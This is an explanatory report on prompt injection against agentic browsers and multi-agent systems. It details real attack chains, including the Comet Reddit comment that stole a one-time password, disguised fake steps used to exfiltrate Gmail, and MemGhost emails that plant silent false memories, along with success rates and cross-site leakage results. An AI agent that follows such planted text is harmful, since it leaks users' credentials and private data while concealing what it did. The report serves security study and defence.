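# Agentic browsers and multi-agent systems as attack surfaces: prompt injection and exposed credentials

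## Agentic browsers, groups of agents and the credentials they hold

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, running in a loop. It reads inputs, chooses an action, carries it out through a tool and reads the result before choosing again. An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in agent that can read pages and, in many products, click, type and navigate for the user. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that pass messages, tasks or shared memory to one another. All of these systems read text that strangers wrote and act with the access rights of the person or firm they work for. An attacker who places the right text where an agent will read it may therefore be able to use those rights. Agents thus enlarge the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker can put something into a system or take something out.

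### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest train to Leeds on Friday. The software around the model sends it the request and a list of tools for opening pages, clicking and typing. The model chooses a step, say opening a timetable site. The software performs that step and adds the text of the page, or a screenshot, to a running record. The model then reads the updated record and chooses the next step, continuing until it finishes or stops to ask the user a question. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this record the interaction history. It holds the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses, so the model's input can still include data from one website while it works on another.

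A chatbot without tools can at worst give a bad answer. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that keeps state over many turns, makes plans, and changes the outside world, sometimes irreversibly, through tools or messages to other agents.

Chu also identifies a weak point in the loop, where most agent software returns tool output to the model without marking it as less trusted. An agent should rank the sources of its instructions, with the developer first, then the operator who deploys it, then the user, and last the environment, meaning everything it reads from pages, files and tools. Chu's survey of 116 papers traces every attack on tool use to this failure to mark tool output. That may be an overstatement, because one person classified the papers and nobody checked the classification independently. The train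 example has the same fault, since the timetable page and the user's request end up in the same record.

### What an agentic browser adds

An ordinary browser displays pages and runs the small programs, called scripts, that come with them, while the user decides where to click. An agentic browser usually adds an assistant in a side panel, where the user types a goal. How much control the agent then has depends on the product. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, compared seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026. The most restrictive gave the model only limited information about a page, in a fixed format. Most of the least restrictive let the agent use the browser much as a person would. Brave, Microsoft Edge and Firefox were among the more restrictive, while ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Anthropic's Claude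 for Chrome gave the agent more power.

The agent also inherits the user's logins. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that people use browsers for banking, health portals and social media, and that an agent added to the browser gets the same access to data and credentials. OpenAI encouraged this from the start by inviting new users, in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, to bring their saved passwords and browsing history.

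OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 and scheduled it to stop working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. Tests of Atlas from early 2026 therefore describe a product that was no longer available by late 2026, though its successor has a comparable reach. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, the extension can read across open tabs, send messages, fill in forms and download files. Its Chrome Web Store listing shows about 7 million users. With the right permissions, it also works on sites where the user has already signed in, such as Gmail or Salesforce. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* lists reading an internal company dashboard as an example.

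Google's equivalent in Chrome is auto browse, which runs on its Gemini models. Google first limited it to the two most expensive subscriptions, then opened it to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India in December 2026 (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*). A Google vice president said he had used it to complete a school lottery form of more than ten pages. It can also book tickets and make restaurant reservations. Google said in a statement in Hindustan Times' *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device into an agentic* that it trains its models to detect prompt injection and that auto browse asks for confirmation before "some sensitive tasks", but Google decides which tasks count as sensitive.

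Perplexity, an AI search company, released Comet in summer 2025 and brought it to phones a year later, according to Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*. In November 2026 users sued the company, alleging that Comet keeps collecting the address of every page they visit after they turn collection off. Perplexity had not responded when CNA published *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. Full page addresses can contain account numbers or even passwords, though the dispute is about privacy and involves no attacker.

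Anthropic's product is a Chrome extension. Its side panel starts in a mode where the model screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs approval. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* tells users to switch to manual approval if they want to review each step.

### Several agents on one job

An agent, called the orchestrator, can divide a task and hand the parts to other agents, called subagents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes multi-agent systems as agents that use tools on delegated authority, share persistent memory, and coordinate through messages.

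An accounts office that gets its invoices by email might use an orchestrator that starts three subagents each morning. The mail agent reads the suppliers' messages and writes a short summary of each invoice, listing the supplier, amount, due date and bank account. The ledger agent compares the summary with the firm's purchase orders and saves the supplier's details in the agents' shared memory, a file that all three can read. The payment agent takes the approved entry and sends the money.

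Only the mail agent sees the email itself. If a stranger writes that a supplier has changed banks, and the mail agent copies this into its summary, the payment agent sees the new account number as part of the firm's own records. Fraudsters try the same trick on human clerks, but a clerk may phone the supplier to check. Chu raises the underlying design question of when an agent should trust an instruction from a fellow agent, as opposed to one from the orchestrator.

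A swarm is a large group of agents that work in parallel and exchange messages with little or no central direction. The accounts office is not a swarm because a single agent assigns the work. That agent's log records who received each task. In a swarm, an investigator may have to reconstruct events from the messages of hundreds of agents.

### Credentials and non-human identities

The three subagents need credentials to do anything in the firm's other systems. A credential is anything that proves identity to a system. Passwords are the most familiar kind, but software relies on several others that people seldom see.

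A session cookie is a small piece of data that a website gives the browser after a login. The browser sends it back with every later request so the user doesn't have to type a password on each page. Someone who copies a valid session cookie can often enter the account without the password or the code that the site would otherwise send to the owner's phone. OpenAI told workspace administrators to remind Atlas users that cookie and session files are sensitive data. The longer a session stays open, the longer a stolen cookie or a misdirected agent can use it. ChatGPT now has a cloud browser that keeps its sessions signed in, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* (2026) quotes OpenAI as admitting that its safeguards "do not eliminate every risk".

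An application programming interface (API) is the set of commands that a service accepts from other software. An API key is a long secret string that a program sends to the service to identify itself. Unless the owner has restricted it, the key works for anyone who holds it until the owner cancels it. An OAuth token lets one application act on a user's account in another, within stated permissions. For example, a calendar app may be able to read a user's mailbox but not send email from it. The user can withdraw the token without changing their password. A service account belongs to a program rather than a particular person.

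In the accounts office, the mail agent might hold an OAuth token for the mailbox, the ledger agent might log in to the accounting system with a service account, and the payment agent might use an API key to access the bank's systems. Each of these is a non-human identity, a term that covers any account or credential used by software, as well as the agents themselves. The principle of least privilege is to give an identity only the access its current task needs. The mail agent could then read messages but not delete them, and the payment agent could pay only suppliers already on a list.

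An agent in a browser often works inside the user's sessions, without an identity of its own. The website then receives the same cookie whether the user or the agent clicked, so it may have no simple way to give the agent fewer permissions than the user.

### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and the same-origin policy

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats an attacker's text as instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text to the agent, as when a visitor tells a shop's chatbot to disregard the shop's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instructions in content that the agent will read, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. Researchers have demonstrated indirect prompt injection on the Comet browser and other products.

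The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection". In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats a stranger's data as commands. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where someone prompts a model to break its safety rules. In his view, developers who confuse the two see only a risk of embarrassing answers and dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem.

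He explains that injection works because everything the model receives becomes one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text, and the model cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. The same model may follow a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

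A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate access rights for someone who lacks them. The term is older than language models. The payment agent becomes a confused deputy if it sends money to the stranger's account. In that case, the bank receives a valid key and an ordinary order, and no password has leaked.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops scripts on one website from reading the content of another. Two pages have the same origin only if their scheme (http or https), host name and port number all match. If a malicious site is open in one tab and a bank in another, the policy stops the malicious site from reading the bank's page or cookies. This is a simple case of information-flow control, which labels data by source and checks the labels before the data can be sent or used. The policy covers only automatic transfers, so a person can still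 copy text from one tab to the other. An agent fits neither case well, because it works automatically, as a script does, but sees what the user sees.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them and sends the private data out. This attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three conditions.

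Willison illustrates the combination with an official tool that connected agents to GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The tool could read public issue reports, which anyone may write, and open private code repositories. It could create pull requests (proposed code changes), through which private material could leave. Willison also lists 14 reports of data-stealing attacks on well-known products between April 2023 and February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, which suggests that it is hard to stop the model from following an attacker's text.

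An agentic browser logged in to its user's accounts usually meets all three conditions without any special setup. The open sessions give it access to private data such as mail, bank statements and company records. Almost any page can contain untrusted text, whether in the article, a comment or an advertisement, and webmail lets strangers send text directly to the agent. The agent can send data out by filling in a form, posting a comment or simply opening a web address that contains the data. A browser may have no way to send data out if its agent can only summarise the current page or needs approval before each request.

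The test covers only data theft. The false invoice does its damage without any secret leaving the firm, because an agent that can pay or delete can cause harm just by acting on malicious text. The test can also mislead if a firm applies it to each agent separately. The mail agent reads strangers' text but cannot send anything outside the firm, while the payment agent can reach the outside but never opens an email. Each might pass alone, but a summary and a shared file connect them, and together they meet all three conditions.

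### How the attack surface grows

An agent may act on any line of a web page or email that a person would simply read and judge. Chu adds that a malicious supplier can hide instructions in the descriptions that accompany tools. Attackers could also use text planted in memory files to attack both the current session and later ones, according to a July 2026 study listed in the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*, though results differed by system, model and objective.

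Each instruction also reaches more systems. A planted sentence that might once have spoiled a chatbot's summary can lead an agent with open sessions to act on the user's mailbox, customer records and calendar in a single task. The harm then depends less on the page containing the text than on which accounts the user had left signed in.

Finally, agents can attack one another through the instructions they exchange. Chu describes how one compromised subagent can pass malicious instructions to agents that trust it, until a whole network is affected. There is little research on this. Chu sorted the 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and by how long an attack takes to unfold, which produced 144 placements because some papers fit more than one category. Only nine of those placements were for slow or dormant attacks on coordination between agents, on the supply of tools and models,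 or on governance.

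## How injected text redirects an agent

Indirect prompt injection takes five steps. The attacker plants text where an agent will read it. A user then gives the agent an ordinary request, such as summarising a page. The software adds the page, including the planted text, to the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it chooses its next action. The model treats the planted text as part of its task and generates a tool call. The software carries out the call with the user's access rights.

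### A Reddit comment and a stolen login

In July 2025 Artem Chaikin, a security engineer at the browser maker Brave, got such an attack to work on Perplexity's Comet. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe the demonstration. The planted text was a comment on Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post, and a spoiler tag covered it so that readers would not see the words unless they clicked. The user opened the discussion in Comet and pressed the button that summarises the page. Comet sent part of the page to its model without separating the user's request from the strangers' text, and the model began to follow the comment:

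1. It opened the user's account page at Perplexity and copied the email address.
2. It went to a slightly altered form of Perplexity's web address, where the existing login did not apply, and started a new login with that email address. Perplexity then emailed the user a one-time password.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the password.
4. It posted the email address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment.

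The attacker could read the reply and take over the Perplexity account. The user did nothing after the first click. The attack needed no flaw in Gmail, which received ordinary requests from a signed-in browser, and the agent posted the stolen data on the same page that contained the instructions. Summarizing a page requires neither reading email nor posting replies. Chaikin and Sahib ask why a browser should be able to open a mailbox when the user only wants a summary of a Reddit discussion.

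Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and made a first fix, which Brave found incomplete on 28 July. A test on 13 August suggested that a later fix had worked, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Brave then added a note to the post saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully mitigated this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported it again.

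Perplexity had seen similar attacks before it released Comet, when it hired Trail of Bits to attack the browser. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes five exploits from that April 2025 audit. Each began with a request to summarise a page and ended with the user's Gmail messages on an attacker's server. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the work helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Three months after the audit, Brave's attack began with the same request and also went through the user's Gmail. The repairs may well have stopped the earlier exploits, but they did not stop Brave's.

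Brave competes with Perplexity and was building its own browsing agent, so it had a commercial interest in the story. But its findings fit those of Trail of Bits, which was paid by Perplexity and wrote that the weaknesses are not unique to Comet. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later note from Brave, also describes the problem as industry-wide and cites several more disclosures.

### Why the model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

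*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection when chatbots had only just begun to read web pages. The researchers tested a small application they had built on GPT-4, with mock tools for search, email and memory. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the open page from a side panel in the Edge browser. For the Bing tests, they put instructions in comments in a page's code, which browsers do not display. Bing Chat followed the instructions and in most cases kept following them for the rest of the conversation. It also accepted text that Microsoft's filters would have blocked if a user had typed it into the chat.

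In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about his plans, his job and whether he wrote under his real name. Once it had a name, it urged him to follow a link. The planted text included the goal and an instruction to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but no suggested topics or techniques.

Greshake and colleagues concluded that the model does not keep data and instructions apart, so having it read a stranger's text is close to running a stranger's program. They demonstrated attacks on 2023 models but gave no success rates, and one attack, on a code-completion tool, was much less effective inside larger programs. Their explanation has held up better than their examples. As Willison says, everything reaches the model as one sequence of tokens. A developer can put markers around a page's text, but the markers are also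 tokens, and an attacker can imitate them. Trail of Bits got Comet to act on page text that copied the layout of a system message or a user request.

Older software had a similar problem and solved it. Programs give commands to many databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search by title, and the programmer puts whatever a visitor types directly into the search command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a title can then add a command, perhaps one that lists every member's home address. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database never reads that text as a command, whatever it contains, and only searches for it as a title.

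Two years before its December 2025 warning, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, now thinks the comparison is dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he argues that a language model has nothing like the separation between instructions and data in a parameterised query, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. In his example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV. If the applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV asking for approval, the model receives that sentence in the same form as the recruiter's instruction.

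Developers can train a model to prioritise some text, mark the untrusted parts or scan for attacks. David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. They make an attack less likely to work, whereas a parameterised query, used against SQL injection, also stops inputs that nobody foresaw. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which is a programming error that developers can fix. He writes that designers who use a language model should assume some risk will remain and ask what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

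David C bases his argument on how the models work, and says that prompt injection "may never" go away in the sense that SQL injection can. His argument leaves open how rare training could make successful attacks. OpenAI has taken a similar position on its own browser agent. Fox News reported that the company considers it unlikely that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection and compares it with scams, which people can reduce but not abolish. Websites adopted SQL databases long before most of them had dealt with SQL injection, and a decade of breaches passed before safer defaults became normal. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if firms build language models into most of their applications before dealing with prompt injection.

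### Where the text gets in

Text can sit in a database for years without effect, but Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* points out that it becomes a possible instruction once an agent reads it. Anything an agent reads is therefore a possible entry point. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) built a test called LivePI around seven entry points, including emails, downloaded files, web pages, code repositories and group chats.

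An attacker can place text on a web page by owning the site or, as in the Comet case, by posting a comment on it. Attackers usually hide the text from people by setting it in white on a white background or putting it in a comment in the page's code. An agent that reads the underlying text still receives all of it. An agent that works only from screenshots would miss white-on-white text, but it can read words inside a picture, and Greshake and colleagues had already constructed an injection hidden in an image for models that accept images. They also describe two-stage injections, in which a short text on the page sends the model elsewhere to fetch a longer one.

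Attackers can leave injected text in plain view if the user will not read the page. Fox News reported that within hours of the launch of ChatGPT Atlas, demonstrations showed that a few words in a Google Doc could change how the browser behaved. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an attack in which a visible, invented email exchange misled the software that summarised it. A filter that looks only for invisible text would miss such a message.

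Email suits an attacker because anyone who knows an address can write to it. The damage depends on what the assistant can do. SecurityWeek's *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email* reports that the researcher Marco Figueroa used white text to make Gemini add a phishing message to its summary of an email, though the reader still had to fall for it. The security firm PromptArmor found a worse flaw in Superhuman, an email program with a built-in AI assistant. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, an injection in one message led the assistant to copy the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones, into a Google form that the attacker could read.

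Calendar invitations can carry injected text in much the same way. A stranger writes the title and the description, and the agent reads both when the user asks what is on tomorrow. Unlike an email, an invitation may stay in view for weeks, until the date of the supposed meeting.

When injected text is in a document, the user often gives it to the agent. Researchers at the security firm Zenity prepared a harmless-looking file and gave it to a ChatGPT account with access to the user's Google Drive. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that the model searched for API keys and sent them to an outside server instead of summarising the file. Greshake and colleagues noted that a user can also transfer an injection by copying a passage from a website and pasting it into a chatbot.

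Many people have opened several of these routes at once. According to a Menlo report quoted in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36 percent of consumers had given an agent access to their email, 33 percent to their web browser, 29 percent to their cloud storage and 27 percent to their calendar.

### How memory outlives the page

An injection on a web page normally lasts only as long as the page stays in the model's context, so it is gone when the user starts a new task. It can last longer if it gets into the agent's memory. Many personal agents keep notes on the user's preferences, contacts and earlier requests, and read them again in later sessions. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, stores its notes in plain text files and loads the most important ones at the start of every session.

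Greshake and colleagues injected text that led their GPT-4 application to save part of the attack in its memory. After they reset the agent, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the last conversation. It then retrieved the saved text and came under the attacker's influence again. Zenity later made an attack persist in a commercial product, ChatGPT. According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary of the firm's attacks, the attacker needed only the victim's email address to control that person's ChatGPT in the current conversation and any future one. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $1,111 reward.

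*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest test so far. The attacker can send only one email, gets no feedback and does not know which model the victim uses. The attack counts as a success only if the agent saves a false memory, its reply to the user gives no sign of this, and the memory changes what the agent does in a later session. One false memory, highlighted in The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), was that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had gone up to $10,000. This memory contains no command, and someone who came across it in a list of notes would have little reason to be suspicious.

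Zhang and colleagues trained a language model, which they call MemGhost, to write the emails, using a copy of a personal agent on their own machines. They rewarded the model when the copy saved the memory without mentioning it. They then tested its emails on 56 new cases. With OpenClaw running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the whole attack worked in 87.5 percent of cases when the agent checked the mail in the background on a schedule, and in 75 percent when a user had asked for the check and could read the reply. For an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 71.4 and 48.2 percent.

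Deleting the email does not undo the attack, because the agent has already copied its content into one of its own files. Unless the agent also recorded the note's source, a later session receives it mixed in with things the user really said. The storage method made little difference. When the researchers replaced OpenClaw's text files with a searchable database, the background attack on GPT-5.4 still worked in 85.7 percent of cases.

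MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false memory in 98.2 percent of the cases where a user was present, but it tended to include its working notes in the reply, so the attack stayed hidden in only 21.4 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agents developers want, which work quietly and report briefly, give the user fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong.

These figures describe what happens once an email has reached an inbox that the agent reads. The researchers did not test whether the messages would get past a spam filter, according to The Hacker News. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. In the computer security cases, the models sometimes saved false advice to memory but later refused to act on it.

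### Open commands and false steps

The best-known injections try to override the user by openly telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Recent models have become good at refusing these. Before testing MemGhost, Zhang and colleagues tried simpler emails on the same 56 cases. Some directly asked the agent to save the memory and not mention it. Others added a command to ignore previous instructions before the same request. The table shows the share of cases in which the whole attack succeeded with the agent running in the background.

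| Model | Direct request | Same request with a command to ignore earlier instructions | MemGhost email |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 71.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 0% | 80.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10.7% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.6% | 0% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 5.4% | 0% | 75.0% |

On Grok 4.1 Fast, an attack that usually worked never succeeded once the extra command was added, most likely because the models have learned to treat this wording as a sign of an attack. The last column shows that this gives little protection against an attacker who avoids the wording, though the comparison is not quite even because MemGhost was trained against a similar agent.

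An injection can instead be disguised as a step in the user's task. Trail of Bits found that when Comet was summarising a page, it would often follow "summarization instructions" on that page. In one exploit, the attacker's page presented its text as split into several parts, which the agent had to collect and join before summarising them. One part redirected the browser to Gmail, so the agent fetched the user's mail as part of the text and handed it over with the rest. Another page presented a fake anti-abuse check, like those on many websites, and the agent copied out the mail to pass it.

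Injected text phrased as a routine step is harder to detect because legitimate pages are full of similar requests, such as to continue on the next page, complete a human-verification check or enter a date in a certain format. An agent that ignored every instruction on a page could not have completed the school lottery form that a Google vice president left to auto browse. A filter for known phrases doesn't help much because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. A check on whether the agent still serves the user's request may also let the false step through, since collecting the parts of an article does serve a request to summarise it. The signs of the attack are that one of the parts is the user's mailbox and that its contents are going to a stranger's website, so a safeguard has to track where data comes from and where it goes as well as check the text.

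Disguising an instruction can make an attack less reliable. In *ECLIPSE*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study a different case, in which the user is the attacker. They note that a single explicit instruction is easy to detect, while an aim spread over several steps is less conspicuous but also less reliable. The agent has to meet each part in the right order, and one mistake can end the attack. Small changes in wording can also matter, sometimes in unexpected ways. One of the Trail of Bits exploits included a false system warning with several accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected the spelling, Comet recognised the warning as a fraud. That was one exploit on a browser that had not yet launched, but it suggests that it is hard to predict whether a model will obey a text from how the text looks.

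Detection also has to come in time. TechRadar reported in October 2026 that researchers at Salt Labs had sent emails with hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to Manus, a general-purpose AI agent. Manus recognised a plain version and warned the owner. When Salt Labs disguised a harmless test program in another email, Manus ran the program before issuing its warning. If the program had sent money or deleted files, the warning would have come after the damage was done. The researchers reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays people who disclose security problems, and say that the attack no longer works.

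## How agentic browsers weaken the separation between websites

Browsers have enforced the same-origin policy since 1995. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, recalls that in the 1990s she had to be careful about which sites she visited, because a single bad page could be enough for an attack. Today a person can open almost any site without first logging out of their bank. An agent that reads one site and types into another can undo much of that protection without breaking the policy.

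### What the policy blocks

An origin consists only of a scheme, host name and port number, so two pages in different folders on a bank's server have the same origin. Their origins would differ if one page loaded over http and the other over https, if only one host name began with "www", or if one page used port 8080 and the other the default port.

The browser labels each script and each piece of data with its origin. When a script on a hostile page tries to read the balance in the user's bank tab, the browser compares the two labels and blocks the attempt because they differ. The same protection applies if the hostile page loads the bank's page in a frame, a panel that displays one page inside another. The user may see the balance in the frame, but the hostile page's script cannot read it.

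Attackers have long had ways around the same-origin policy. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a script into a page of the target site, for example through a comment that the site fails to sanitise. The script then runs with the target's origin. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the user's session cookie. The hostile page cannot read the reply, but the other site may still act on the request. Web developers spent about two decades building defences against both attacks.

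### How an agent carries data across

Suppose the user asks an agent to check an insurance claim and then answer a question on a forum. On the insurer's site, the agent reads the user's home address, which enters its interaction history. It then opens the forum, where a stranger's post contains planted instructions. The agent follows them and posts the address in a reply.

The browser gave the text of the insurer's page to the agent, as it was built to do, and later received ordinary typing in a text box. No script on the forum read the insurer's page. The policy lets people copy text between sites because that is their choice, but this user did not choose to copy anything. Wang and colleagues compare the planted text to a script that runs in the agent instead of the page.

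Trail of Bits audited several agentic browsers and sorted risky data flows into four classes by how data enters or leaves the agent's context. The firm did not name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

| Class | Direction of the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the outside network into the agent's context | The agent reads a web page or PDF that an attacker wrote |
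| CTX_IN (context in) | From the user's websites into the context | The agent opens the user's mailbox |
| REV_CTX_IN (reverse context in) | From the context into the user's websites or browser data | The agent logs the user in somewhere or adds to the browsing history |
| CTX_OUT (context out) | From the context to the outside network | The agent opens a web address that contains private data |

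Injection alone can mislead the user. The testers got an agent to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. Combining injection with REV_CTX_IN let them silently log a user in to an attacker-controlled account, where the user might enter private information. Injection with CTX_OUT leaks the conversation, and adding CTX_IN extends the theft to any site where the user is signed in. Chaikin's Reddit attack on Comet used injection, CTX_OUT and CTX_IN.

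The classes show a developer where to block an attack, but some steps are harder to block than others. Trail of Bits counts almost any tool that can make a web request as a possible way to leak data. When a browser limited the sites an agent could contact, the testers still got data out through side channels, including ordinary web searches.

In one of the firm's attacks, the attacker sent the user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names or parts of other messages, and nothing crossed an origin until that data left. The planted text and the private data came from the same site, so a rule that separates sites could not have kept the agent from reading both. Any site that mixes strangers' posts with private material has this problem.

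### Which agents read across sites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how well seven agentic browsers kept websites separate. They built pages about a fictional person called Alice, each mentioning a different animal that she liked. One page about cats, for example, contained a frame from a second domain about horses. If an agent answered that Alice liked cats and horses, it had read both the page and the frame. The researchers ran the tests by hand in late January and early February 2026. They recorded a behaviour if it occurred even once, and tried at least three times before recording that it did not, so the results don't estimate how often each behaviour occurs.

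Four agents read frames from other sites: ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode (in which it operates the browser), Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not, nor did Atlas outside Agent Mode. They ignored even frames from the same site, which is stricter than the policy requires.

In Firefox this strictness came from the design. The browser sent text to the model only when the user pressed a button to summarise the page, and it left out the frames. It also showed the user the whole prompt in the chat window. Edge was less consistent, because its agent seemed not to detect frames but was the only one that read tabs from other sites without asking permission.

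Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could also read a password that the page displayed as dots. Only Claude for Chrome could run new JavaScript in a page, including inside a frame from another site, because Anthropic built it as an extension with access to all domains.

The researchers completed an attack on Atlas using a hostile page that contained a frame from a different site. When the user asked for a summary, planted text led the agent to include the frame's content and enter the summary in a form that automatically sent it to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in the other direction, using text in a frame to steal content from the page around it. That direction is more worrying in practice because an ordinary page may well contain a third party's advertisement, whereas many sites with private data block other sites from framing them, or the browser withholds the user's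 cookies in the frame.

In Chrome with Gemini, Claude and Comet, the researchers found the access that such an attack needs but no injection that worked. They tried only one crude instruction, which the models refused, and did not set out to write a better one. They argue that the separation between sites now depends on the models refusing such instructions. An ordinary browser enforces that separation with an origin check, which a script cannot bypass through persuasive wording.

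They also described how an agent could repeat false information from its history, even without a planted instruction. Near the end of the tests, Comet drew on earlier pages and chats to list seven animals that Alice liked. In the same way, a fake banking site could leave a false telephone number in an agent's history, and the agent might give it to the user weeks later as the bank's own.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave all the vendors more than 60 days' notice. According to the paper, Brave, Google and Microsoft replied thoughtfully, while OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack. The paper lists Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity as not having replied. According to the University of Washington's later account, Perplexity also declined the report.

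OpenAI's reason has some basis, since the Atlas demonstration used a simplified injection on a test page. But the study examined what an agent can reach after an injection succeeds, which a stronger injection would not have changed. OpenAI also had fuller evidence from Zenity, which on 11 January, before the Washington tests began, had reported two complete attacks on Atlas.

Microsoft supported the research with gifts. The researchers rated its browser, Edge, among the safer ones, but also reported that it can freely access other tabs. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. In a Q&A dated 15 April, Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead advise caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome. They mention Google's Agent Origin Sets, which restrict an agent to sites related to its task, but could not tell how well the browser judges which sites are related.

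### How often data crosses

Wang and colleagues used their benchmark, SOPBench, to measure what the Washington study had shown to be possible. It pairs a source page, which holds private data, with a sink page, where the agent might write that data. The sources cover ten kinds of site: shopping, banking, airlines, email, calendars, messages, human resources, documents, insurance and pharmacies. The sinks imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are synthetic, so no real person's data was at risk.

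In a typical run, the user asks the agent to do a task involving private data on the source page, such as finding the details of an order. The user then gives it an ordinary task on the sink page, such as replying to a comment. The attacker has planted a request on the sink page for the data from the source page. If the agent writes the data into the sink page, Wang and colleagues call it a proactive violation. In a passive violation, the agent moves the data without any attack.

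The benchmark counts a run as a violation only if the agent's text exactly matches the data the attacker asked for. It does not count runs in which the agent leaks half an address or paraphrases a prescription, so the violation rates may understate how much information gets out.

In tests of BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, the violation rate depended heavily on the destination. With GPT-5.4 as the model and manually written attack text, the rate on Reddit pages ranged from 0.03 for human resources data to 0.42 for shopping data. On Google Forms it ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, and was 1.00 for nine of the ten kinds of source. This is probably because forms exist to collect information, so a request for an address looks normal there. In the threat model, the attacker can also own the whole form, but controls only a post or comment on Reddit.

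The rate also depends on the software around the model. With GPT-5.4, shopping data and Reddit pages, it was 0.42 in BrowserOS, compared with 0.90 in VisualWebArena and 0.93 in SeeAct, two older research systems. BrowserOS gives its model a standing warning about prompt injection, which may explain part of the difference.

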